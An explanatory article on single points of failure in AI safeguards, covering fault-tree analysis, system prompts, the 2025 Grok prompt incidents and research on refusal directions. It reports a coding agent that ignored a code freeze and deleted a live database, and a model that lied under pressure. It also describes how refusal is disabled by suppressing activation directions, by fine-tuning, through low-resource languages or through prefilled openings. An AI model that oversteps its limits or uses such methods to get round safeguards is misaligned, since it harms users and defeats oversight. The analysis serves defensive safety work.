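# Single points of failure in AI safeguards

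## What is a single point of failure in an AI system?

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes a whole system fail. If a server has only one power supply, that supply is a single point of failure, and a second one that takes over automatically would remove it. The idea comes from reliability engineering, which studies how aircraft, reactors and computer networks break down. In an AI system, the failure that matters for safety is usually a harmful answer or action, and the components are the safeguards against it: training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, written instructions, and filters that screen inputs and outputs. The system has a single point of failure when removing or defeating one of these safeguards is enough to make it unsafe.

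Whether a safeguard is a single point of failure depends more on how the system's parts connect than on how good each part is. Even an excellent safeguard is a single point of failure if it has no backup, while an unreliable one may not be if the system has several others.

### Fault trees and cut sets

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that, in dependable computing, a system fails when it departs from its specified or expected behavior. The cause of the failure is called a fault, which may be a broken component or a mistake in the design.

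Engineers draw a fault tree to work out which faults lead to which failure. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) explain the method for NASA's engineers in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. The analyst picks one undesired event, called the top event, and traces it back to its causes through gates. An event above an AND gate happens only if all its causes occur, while an event above an OR gate needs only one. A cut set is a set of component failures that together are enough to bring about the top event, and it is minimal if every one of them is needed. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure. IEEE's overview, *Fault Tree Analysis*, defines the term in almost the same words.

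Whether a system has a single point of failure depends on the top event, the failure being analysed. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two valves in series. Unwanted water reaches the far end only if both valves let it through, but one blocked valve is enough to stop water that is needed. Filters around an AI model work the same way. A harmful answer gets out only if every filter misses it, while any one filter can wrongly stop a harmless answer. The same pair of filters can therefore have no single point of failure for safety but two for usefulness, which is part of why companies do not simply keep adding filters.

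### The parts of a control architecture

The control architecture of an AI system is everything, inside and outside the model, that limits what the system does. A safeguard is any component of that architecture meant to prevent harmful output or action.

A language model consists mainly of weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Some developers keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and selling access. Others publish open weights, which anyone may download, run and change. In an *International AI Safety Report* update on safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

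Activations are the temporary numbers that a model computes from its weights and the text it is processing. Someone running the model can inspect and change them during the computation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes methods that find a direction in the activations associated with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it to change the model's behavior. A refusal direction is one such direction, and its strength largely determines whether the model refuses. Researchers test such claims by ablation, which means removing one component or internal feature to see what depended on it.

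Safety training makes a model less likely to produce harmful output. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the training shifts the model toward the kinds of answers they rated well. The most visible result is refusal, in which the model declines a request. Refusal is stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, so further training can weaken it. Companies routinely fine-tune finished models, meaning they train them further on additional data, mostly for harmless purposes. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard in the weights survives attempts to train or edit it away.

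A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or deployer puts before the user's text. The model receives it as text, much like the user's message, and it has an effect only because training has made the model inclined to follow it.

A classifier, or guard model, is a separate model that checks whether an input or output is acceptable. It can check the request before the main model answers (an input filter) or the answer before the user gets it (an output filter). Some systems also have a fallback model, which answers when a classifier blocks the main model from answering.

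Monitoring means watching a system for signs of harmful use. Bengio and colleagues list the hardware and the model's inputs, internal computations, written reasoning and outputs as places to monitor. Some monitoring works fast enough to stop an answer, while the rest produces logs and flags that staff can act on later.

Access limits govern who may use a system and for what. They include accounts, bans, caps on the number of requests, and the requirement that a person confirm an AI agent's plan before the agent acts on it.

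Who can remove each of these safeguards depends on where it sits in the system. The table assumes the usual commercial arrangement, in which a developer hosts a model, another company builds a product on it, and the public uses the product. The last column instead covers a person with a copy of the weights on a private machine.

| Safeguard | User | Deploying company | Developer | Anyone holding the weights |
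|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training and refusal | No | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Controls on activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | No | Yes, its own | Yes, its own | Yes |
| Input and output classifiers | No | Yes, those it runs | Yes, those it runs | Yes; they do not come with the weights |
| Monitoring | No | Yes, its own | Yes, its own | Yes; nobody else sees the use |
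| Access limits | No | Yes, for its product | Yes | Yes; no account is necessary |

Every entry in the user's column is "no", yet users often get past safeguards by finding inputs that a safeguard handles wrongly, while the safeguard stays in place. The last column is all "yes". Bengio and colleagues cite analyses that found numerous open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed by fine-tuning.

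### A worked example

Take a hosted model with trained refusal, an input filter and an output filter. The top event, H, is that a user sends a harmful request and gets a harmful answer. Let R stand for the failure of refusal, I for a miss by the input filter and O for a miss by the output filter. All of them have to happen. With a dot for "and", the tree is a single AND gate:

H = R · I · O

The only minimal cut set is {R, I, O}. It has three members, so there is no single point of failure.

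Now suppose that both filters run on one guard model, perhaps because a second one would cost more. Let G be a failure of that guard model, for instance a topic that it does not recognize as dangerous. Let i and o be failures peculiar to the input and output filter, such as a broken connection. Each filter now fails if G happens or if its own private fault does. With a plus sign for "or":

H = R · (G + i) · (G + o) = R · G + R · i · o

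The expression on the right has two minimal cut sets, {R, G} and {R, i, o}, so two failures are now enough to make the system fail. Counting boxes is a poor way to judge it, because a diagram of the product would still show three boxes.

Finally, suppose that someone downloads the weights and runs the model at home. The filters are software on the company's servers, and they stay behind. I and O have stopped being things that might happen and become certain, which leaves

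H = R

Refusal is now a single point of failure, although nothing about it has changed. What changed is what surrounded it.

For illustration, suppose that refusal and each filter each fail on one harmful request in a hundred, and that these failures are independent. The first system then gives a harmful answer to one harmful request in a million. The second does so for one in ten thousand if every filter miss comes from the shared guard model. The third does so for one in a hundred, which is an optimistic estimate because someone who has the weights can also deliberately weaken refusal.

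The third case can also apply to a closed model, because someone could steal the weights. Adding theft, T, to the hosted model's tree creates the cut set {R, T}, so the security of the developer's servers is also part of the control architecture. With open weights, T has in effect already happened, because anyone can obtain them.

Fault trees of this kind can miss failures that occur when every component is working correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unforeseen interactions among such components, and they give the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima as examples. In an AI system, a harmful project could reach the model as a series of requests that are each innocent in isolation. Every filter would judge every request correctly, so no cut set of component failures would describe what went wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby still concentrate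 on component failure because, they argue, present AI components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of trouble by themselves. That seems a reasonable place to start, provided nobody treats a clean fault tree as proof of safety.

### Defense in depth and its weak spot

Defense in depth is the use of several safeguards so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai calculate how much this can help. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently and harm requires all ten to fail. But if the ten always fail together, the risk is 0.1, which is ten times the risk with the single technique.

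Most people now picture this with an analogy from the psychologist James Reason (2000), who in *Human error* compared defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason attributed the holes to active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers built in and that can lie dormant for years. Bengio and colleagues adapt the picture to AI, with slices for training, deployment, monitoring after deployment and, finally, society's capacity to absorb harm.

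The Swiss cheese model fits AI less well than its popularity suggests. Perneger (2005) notes in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that it directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Unlike hospital patients, people who attack AI systems deliberately look for the holes in each slice, and one crowd-sourced study cited by Bengio and colleagues collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Against such attackers, whether any path through all the slices exists matters much more than how often one opens by chance. Perneger also surveyed 85 health-care professionals who said they knew the model well. About 89% agreed that plugging a hole makes a system safer, but only 32% chose adding a slice, which defense in depth recommends. The sample was small and self-selected, but the results suggest that people who use the model disagree somewhat about what it implies.

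Holes line up far more often than chance would predict when the slices have something in common. Common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards together because they share a weakness or dependency. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a case with three redundant components, each of which fails one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. Now let 1% of failures have a cause that takes out the other two components as well. The chance of losing all three becomes

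0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in a hundred thousand, which is 10,000 times the independent figure. Cutting the shared fraction to one in a thousand still leaves a risk 1,000 times too high. Almost all of the danger sits in the small shared part, and making each component somewhat better hardly touches it.

The shared guard model in the worked example is an easy common cause to deal with because an analyst can show it on a diagram. Two guard models from different companies may also miss the same requests if they were trained on similar examples. A diagram would show them as separate, so an analyst can only find out how often this happens by measuring it. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise engineers to add an allowance for common causes wherever identical active components back each other up, and to add it when in doubt.

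### When a safeguard gives no answer

Every safeguard that runs on a computer will at some point crash, time out or return nothing, and its designer has to choose beforehand what happens then. A fail-open safeguard allows whatever it was supposed to check, and a fail-closed one blocks it. In the worked example, a fail-open guard model adds all its outages to G.

Security engineers have long preferred systems that deny access by default. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* traces this preference to eight design principles that the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. Under one of them, the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless it finds a reason to permit it. The argument for this principle is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A legitimate user who is wrongly refused will complain,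 whereas if a system permits access unless it finds a reason to refuse, it can admit the wrong person and the mistake may go unnoticed.

Most filters around chatbots look for signs of harm and pass everything else. A general-purpose assistant probably has to work this way, since nobody can list in advance all the requests it should accept. But when these filters miss something harmful, the miss tends to go unnoticed, even if the filter fails closed, blocking everything during an outage. Massacci doubts that denial is always a sufficient default, now that software runs cars and planes. Brakes, for example, are unsafe if they ignore a command they cannot verify. The same worry applies to an AI agent that a filter halts halfway through a task.

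### Removed, bypassed or misconfigured

A removed safeguard is no longer running. According to Reason, the operators at Chernobyl created the immediate trigger for the explosion by switching off one safety system after another. In AI, the evidence about removal comes from ablation and from fine-tuned copies of open models, where researchers take out the safeguard and count the harmful answers. These experiments show how much the remaining components can block on their own, but they show little about users of hosted products, who cannot remove safeguards.

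A bypassed safeguard still runs but gives the wrong verdict. Bypasses are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a harmful request gets a harmful answer. This rate depends on the attackers as much as on the safeguard, and it depends heavily on how many tries they get. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection, which uses inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, succeeds about half the time when attackers have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, and a developer could quote either figure. For a system with several layers, the most useful measure is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through. It equals the product of the layers' separate miss rates only if the layers fail independently.

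A misconfigured safeguard works as built but has been set up wrongly. A company might launch a product without connecting the output filter, or leave a threshold at the value it used for testing. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat misconfiguration separately from failure because the remedy may differ. For example, a valve that someone left closed needs to be opened rather than replaced. They also mention check valves that workers installed backwards, which went unnoticed because nobody tested them afterwards. Audits of live systems and incident reports can detect misconfigurations that laboratory attacks on a correctly installed filter cannot. A misconfiguration can also be a common cause, since one wrong setting may disconnect both filters at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues always give a human error its own place in the fault tree when it can disable two or more components.

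## Can a system prompt serve as a safeguard?

A system prompt can make harmful behavior much rarer, but it cannot rule any behavior out, because it works only when the model follows it. It is also the easiest safeguard to change, since anyone with edit access can reverse its effect with a single change.

### Instructions in a stream of text

The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one sequence of text. If the model works as an agent, the web pages, files and tool results it reads join the same sequence. Markers separate the parts, but the same weights process all of them, and nothing in the computation makes the system prompt binding. If a shop's system prompt forbids discounts and a customer writes that the manager has just approved one, the model has to infer whether the ban still applies.

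A system prompt may contain instructions from several companies. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how these instructions are layered before the user's message. For example, according to the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's safety report on a coding model, xAI inserts its own safety prompt before every conversation and puts the customer's system message after it. The customer can add restrictions but cannot remove xAI's text.

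Developers train models to rank the parts of their input by source, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's rules usually come first, then the deploying company's, then the user's, and last any text that an agent finds while working. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared this training with the cheaper option of describing the ranking in the system prompt. The trained model was far more robust, probably because a description in the system prompt has little effect on a model that does not already give that prompt priority. Adding the description to the trained model sometimes helped further.

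A model obeys its system prompt because of habits trained into its weights. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can internally give too much priority to a user's unsafe request and follow it even though the system prompt is still in place. The prompt's text is not stored in the weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained habit of obeying system prompts without the developer's own prompt, and can write any other prompt in its place.

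### How often models obey

In early 2025, models often failed to follow the ranking of instructions even in simple cases. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave six models conflicting system and user instructions and counted how often they followed the higher-priority one. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 40.8% of the time on average, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did so only 16.4% of the time. Larger size didn't help much, as the smaller GPT-4o mini did slightly better than GPT-4o.

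The best models have improved a lot since then. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 models on user requests that conflicted with a rule in the system prompt. When the user openly challenged the rule, GPT-5.4 kept to it in 99.2% of cases and a Claude Opus model in 95.5%. The rates were lower, at 97.0% and 89.2%, when the request looked ordinary and the model had to notice for itself that fulfilling it would break the rule.

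These rates are good enough for product rules such as staying on topic, but less reassuring for a safeguard that people attack repeatedly. If attempts were independent, a user would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 23 tries at a 3% failure rate, or about six at 10.8%. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer tries.

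Weaker models still do badly when the user's instructions conflict with the system message. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Under such conflicts, the compliance score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, fell to 17.3, and larger models were no longer reliably better than smaller ones. The paper suggests that models react to the surface form of the user's message rather than to whether it conflicts with the system message. The gap between open and indirect challenges in *IH-Benchmark* fits that explanation.

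Results for agents vary even more. In *IH-Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the user over conflicting text from a tool every time. xAI tests its models with AgentDojo, in which attackers try to pull an agent away from the task in its system prompt. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time against the model in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and 33% of the time against its successor in the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI did not explain the difference, and the test conditions may have changed between the two reports. Still, a newer model is not necessarily better at resisting these attacks.

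### The Grok incidents of 2025

All these tests depend on the system prompt containing the right instructions. At xAI, whose Grok account answers users' questions on the social network X, the instructions were wrong at least three times in 2025.

On May 14 at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made an unauthorized change to the Grok account's prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic," according to an xAI statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

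xAI reversed the change. It admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt edits, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised more checks on employees' changes. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review them, IT-Online reported. xAI had already blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

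Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of the July failure, which came from a software update, not a rogue employee. The failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when an update to software upstream of the model restored a set of old instructions. These changed how Grok interpreted users' posts and made it susceptible to extremist views in them. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the account. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

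xAI and Musk gave somewhat different accounts of the cause. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI called the faulty update "independent of the underlying language model." In a July 12 post reproduced by Maginative (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behavior with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level."

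Both accounts are probably partly right. The old instructions set off the behavior, but a model with different training might not have followed them. The failure needed both a bad prompt and a model that would follow it. Because the second condition was already met, the prompt was a single point of failure.

The incidents also show that a bad prompt can make the model produce harmful material for people asking about an unrelated topic, such as baseball, whereas a failed filter only lets through material that somebody asked for or that the model happened to produce. The control architecture therefore has to include the review process for prompt edits and the software that assembles the prompt.

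### How far xAI relied on the prompt

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out at the time. The model card followed in August, and it put a great deal of weight on the prompt. Instructions in the system prompt were the "primary safeguard" against tendencies such as deception, political bias and manipulation. The prompt also contained the company's refusal policy and a warning about attempts to get around it.

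Separate filters covered biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. For hacking, xAI judged the refusal policy enough by itself, on the grounds that its models were still much worse at hacking than human professionals.

Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in xAI's own chat tests, but it lied in 43% of cases on a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, even though xAI had added an instruction to be honest. xAI said the system prompt sharply reduced deception and harmful answers, but it did not publish the model's rates without the prompt, so outsiders cannot tell how much the prompt helped.

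xAI reported that the fixed safety prompt for Grok Code Fast 1 reduced the amount of training required. This saves money, but it means the prompt and the trained refusals are not really separate safeguards. If the prompt went missing, the model's refusals might be weaker than if xAI had trained it to refuse without one. Testing the model without the prompt would settle the question, but xAI published no such test for harmful requests.

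xAI's later documents give training a larger role. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, from the end of 2025, states that the most basic safeguard against malicious use is to "train and instruct" models to decline. xAI trained Grok 4.20, released in 2026, on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, which should store more of that policy in the model's weights.

xAI ran an automated audit of its Grok models that included system prompts encouraging misuse. The violation rate under those prompts was 0.16 for Grok 4, 0.20 for Grok 4.1 and 0.32 for Grok 4.20. xAI attributed the rise to Grok 4.20's improved ability to follow system prompts. Better prompt following makes both well-meant and malicious system prompts more effective, and the company deploying a model is usually free to write its own.

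By August 2026, xAI was using system prompts to support other safeguards. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes safety training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, system prompts that steer it toward honesty and give special attention to weapons, and filters for the most severe harms on "some deployment surfaces." Where those filters are absent, the other two safeguards both depend on the model's judgment, so a user who misleads the model may defeat both.

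SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, released Grok 4.7 with new safeguards in September, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). On its news page, xAI now describes Grok's safeguards as "built in layers" and names refusal training first.

### Written rules and enforced permissions

The difference between asking a model not to do something and preventing it from doing so matters most for agents, which can act without a person checking every step. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his approval, but it deleted his live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

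That remedy restricts the agent's access instead of relying on it to follow instructions. Lemkin's instruction protected the data only as long as the agent followed it, because the agent could still delete the data. An agent that can reach only a development copy cannot delete the live data, even if it misreads its instructions or an attacker tricks it. The database software enforces the limit regardless of what the conversation contains.

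*OctoBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, includes a case in which the system prompt forbids a command that can permanently discard a programmer's unsaved work, while the user's instructions conflict with the ban. The test records whether the agent runs the command. The system prompt does not block the command, so the computer will run it if the agent issues it. If the agent's account lacked permission to run it, the agent's choice would hardly matter.

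In a fault tree, an enforced permission adds a component that fails for different reasons than the model does. Harm occurs only if the agent attempts the harmful action and the permission is missing or wrong. A prompt rule is much less independent of the model's refusal training, since one confusion in the model can defeat both.

Permissions cover only what software can recognize, such as a command, a file, an account or a sum of money. No database setting can express "do not mislead the customer." Permissions can also get in the way of legitimate work, since an agent that may never delete anything cannot remove files it created, and people under pressure tend to grant more access than a task needs. A reasonable policy is to use permissions to enforce every rule that software can check, and to use the prompt for rules that require judgment.

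### What prompts do well

System prompts are quick to correct. Soon after its launch, Grok 4 was searching the web for its own surname and finding the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. In mid-July, xAI responded by editing the prompt (Willison, 2025). One new line told the model to base its responses on its own independent analysis. Retraining the model would have taken much longer.

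Including a refusal policy in the system prompt can also make refusals more accurate. xAI found that when the prompt contained the policy, Grok 4 reasoned explicitly about it and refused more of the harmful requests, without refusing those that lacked clear harmful intent. With the safety prompt, Grok Code Fast 1 was much less likely to invent policies.

Outsiders can also check a published prompt line by line, which nobody can do with a model's billions of weights. A prompt lets a deploying company set rules that the developer could not have anticipated, such as which products a shop assistant may discuss, at almost no cost. Reviewing each edit before it goes live would slow down some urgent corrections, but an hour's delay is worth accepting because a bad edit reaches every user at once.

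## Does a model's refusal depend on one internal feature?

In most of the open models researchers have tested, suppressing a single direction in the activations stops most refusals and leaves the model's other abilities almost intact. Later work found that many features contribute to refusal, and that the suppression is less effective on at least one model and a few topics. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the largest hosted models.

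### A direction found by subtraction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations of chat models reading harmful requests with those of the same models reading harmless ones. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, called the refusal direction, points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. A request's score is how far its activations lie along this direction.

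Such a direction proves little by itself. Harmful and harmless requests differ in vocabulary, tone and subject, and the direction could reflect any of these rather than refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore suppressed the direction while models processed harmful requests, to see whether refusals stopped, and added it while models processed harmless requests, to see whether refusals appeared. If both happen, the direction is necessary for refusal and sufficient to cause it.

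Suppose a toy model has only two activations, which average (2, 2) on harmless requests and (5, 6) on harmful ones. The difference between these averages is (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Dividing the vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), so a request's score is 0.6 times its first activation plus 0.8 times its second. The average score is 2.8 for harmless requests and 7.8 for harmful ones, and the model refuses any request that scores above 5.

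A harmful request at (6, 5) scores 7.6, and the model refuses it. Suppressing the arrow's direction sets that score to zero, so the model no longer refuses. This doesn't change anything at right angles to the arrow, such as the request's subject, so the model can still tell what the request is about. A harmless request at (2, 3) scores only 3.6, and the model would normally answer it. Adding the arrow moves the request to (5, 7), where it scores 8.6 and the model refuses it.

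### What the two tests found

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Suppressing the direction reduced refusals and produced harmful answers, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful."

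For six of the models, Arditi and colleagues also measured attack success rates on a separate set of 159 harmful requests:

| Model | No intervention, default system prompt | Direction suppressed, default system prompt | Direction suppressed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
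| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

In the Qwen models, the refusal direction is close to a single point of failure. With the direction removed, Llama 2 still refused most requests as long as its default system prompt was present, so its minimal cut set contained both the direction and the prompt. This is unusually direct evidence that a system prompt can back up another safeguard. The backup is weak against this kind of attack, though, because the attacker can also leave out the prompt. Further analysis suggested that prompt wording alone does not explain the difference between the models, although Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal. Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts in general.

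Suppression did little other damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a test of general knowledge, down from 79.9%. Scores fell more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. The small side effects matter because suppression would have shown little about how refusal works if it had stopped refusals by making the model generally confused.

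The refusal direction also seems to play a part in some attacks that bypass refusal. Adding certain strings of apparently meaningless text to a harmful request makes a model answer it. Arditi and colleagues found that one such string suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length did not. A user may therefore be able to exploit the same weak point through the input, without access to the model's internals, though this evidence comes from one string and one very small model.

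### Recognizing harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what their direction represents. It might represent refusal itself, or it might represent "harm" or "danger", which then leads the model to refuse.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied requests that models handle wrongly. They examined activations in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the end of the user's request and again just before the answer begins. At the earlier point, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but at the later point they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The model apparently represents harmfulness first and refusal afterwards, and the second step can fail even when the first has worked.

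This gives two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2 they are nearly at right angles, with a similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way. Adding either one can make a model refuse a harmless request, so counting refusals cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

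When asked whether a request to make a cake was harmful, the model answered "No." Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction left it at "No." When asked the same about a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly," and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No." The refusal direction seems to push the model toward refusal wording, even when that wording gives the wrong answer about harm. The separation between the two directions is imperfect. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers said that steering can give mixed outputs, and that the model sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer.

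If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, it may still represent harmful requests as harmful after it stops refusing them. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept such requests left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. They also built a detector that uses this signal. On harmful requests phrased persuasively, the detector was right 75% of the time with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model.

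A company hosting a model could add such a detector as a safeguard, though the detector would miss any harm that the model does not represent. *HARC* (2026) aims to strengthen the model itself by fine-tuning it to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together.

### The same direction in many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used English requests to find a refusal direction, then tested the effect of suppressing it on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Harmful answers increased greatly in the other languages too, even though safety training relies heavily on English.

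They then tried refusal directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai on three models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. Whichever language the direction came from, the models complied with close to 90% or more of harmful requests in every language where they had previously refused reliably. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel. Refusal in French is therefore not a backup for refusal in English, because the same intervention disables both.

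Yoruba was the exception. The three models answered between 56.6% and 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any suppression. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut its compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended this work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Suppressing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%, nearly as much as suppressing the English direction did. Suppressing the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%, and suppressing the Bashkir direction only to 6%. Ivanova concludes that if a model rarely refuses in a language, the direction found in that language is too weak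 or noisy to control refusal in any language.

Users can get past the model's refusals in Tajik without attacking it. The weak point in Tajik and Bashkir probably comes earlier than the refusal direction. Ivanova found that the model's activations barely separated harmful from harmless requests in these languages, but separated them much more in English. Adding the English refusal direction still cut compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, so the refusal mechanism partly works in both languages, though it may seldom be triggered.

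### The first few words of an answer

Refusal also depends heavily on how an answer begins. Models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on those before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with and without safety training. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

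Starting an answer with one of these stock phrases prevented most harmful answers, even in models without safety training. The Llama model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of a refusal and let the model continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Conversely, when an answer already began with part of a harmful reply, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

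Qi and colleagues then compared the probabilities that versions of the models with and without safety training gave to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, which means safety training had mostly changed how the models start their answers.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example answers do not normally begin a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. When training scores the model's own answers instead, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful continuation for the training to penalize.

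This finding is about when a model commits to refusing, while the refusal direction is the signal that causes it to commit. Both probably describe the same narrow decision, since Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal just before the answer begins. If so, they are not two independent weaknesses, and fixing only one might help less than it appears to.

Qi and colleagues found that models often became more robust after training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment. The decision no longer came in the opening words, but it kept a good deal of its influence. Overwriting it still made replies safer or less safe, although the training also made the text after it more resistant.

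### More than one direction

Other researchers soon disputed the claim in Arditi and colleagues' title that a single direction mediates refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters for other directions that control refusal. In every model they found several basic directions that control refusal, as do mixtures of them. They call the set of these mixtures a concept cone. The cones had up to five dimensions, although their effect weakened as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions.

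Directions at right angles can still belong to one mechanism, because suppressing one may weaken the other later in the computation. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that could be suppressed without affecting one another. They found several, and suppressing any one of them let through clearly more harmful answers than suppressing a random direction. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the effect grew as more of them were suppressed together, and suppressing four had a larger effect than suppressing the direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method.

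In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extended the question to 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime and refusals of requests that were incomplete or asked for something the model could not do. They computed a direction for each kind in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles.

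Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful requests in a test set and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this shared effect to a single control knob. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. Some led the model to cite safety or the law, and others to stress that it was not human or did not understand.

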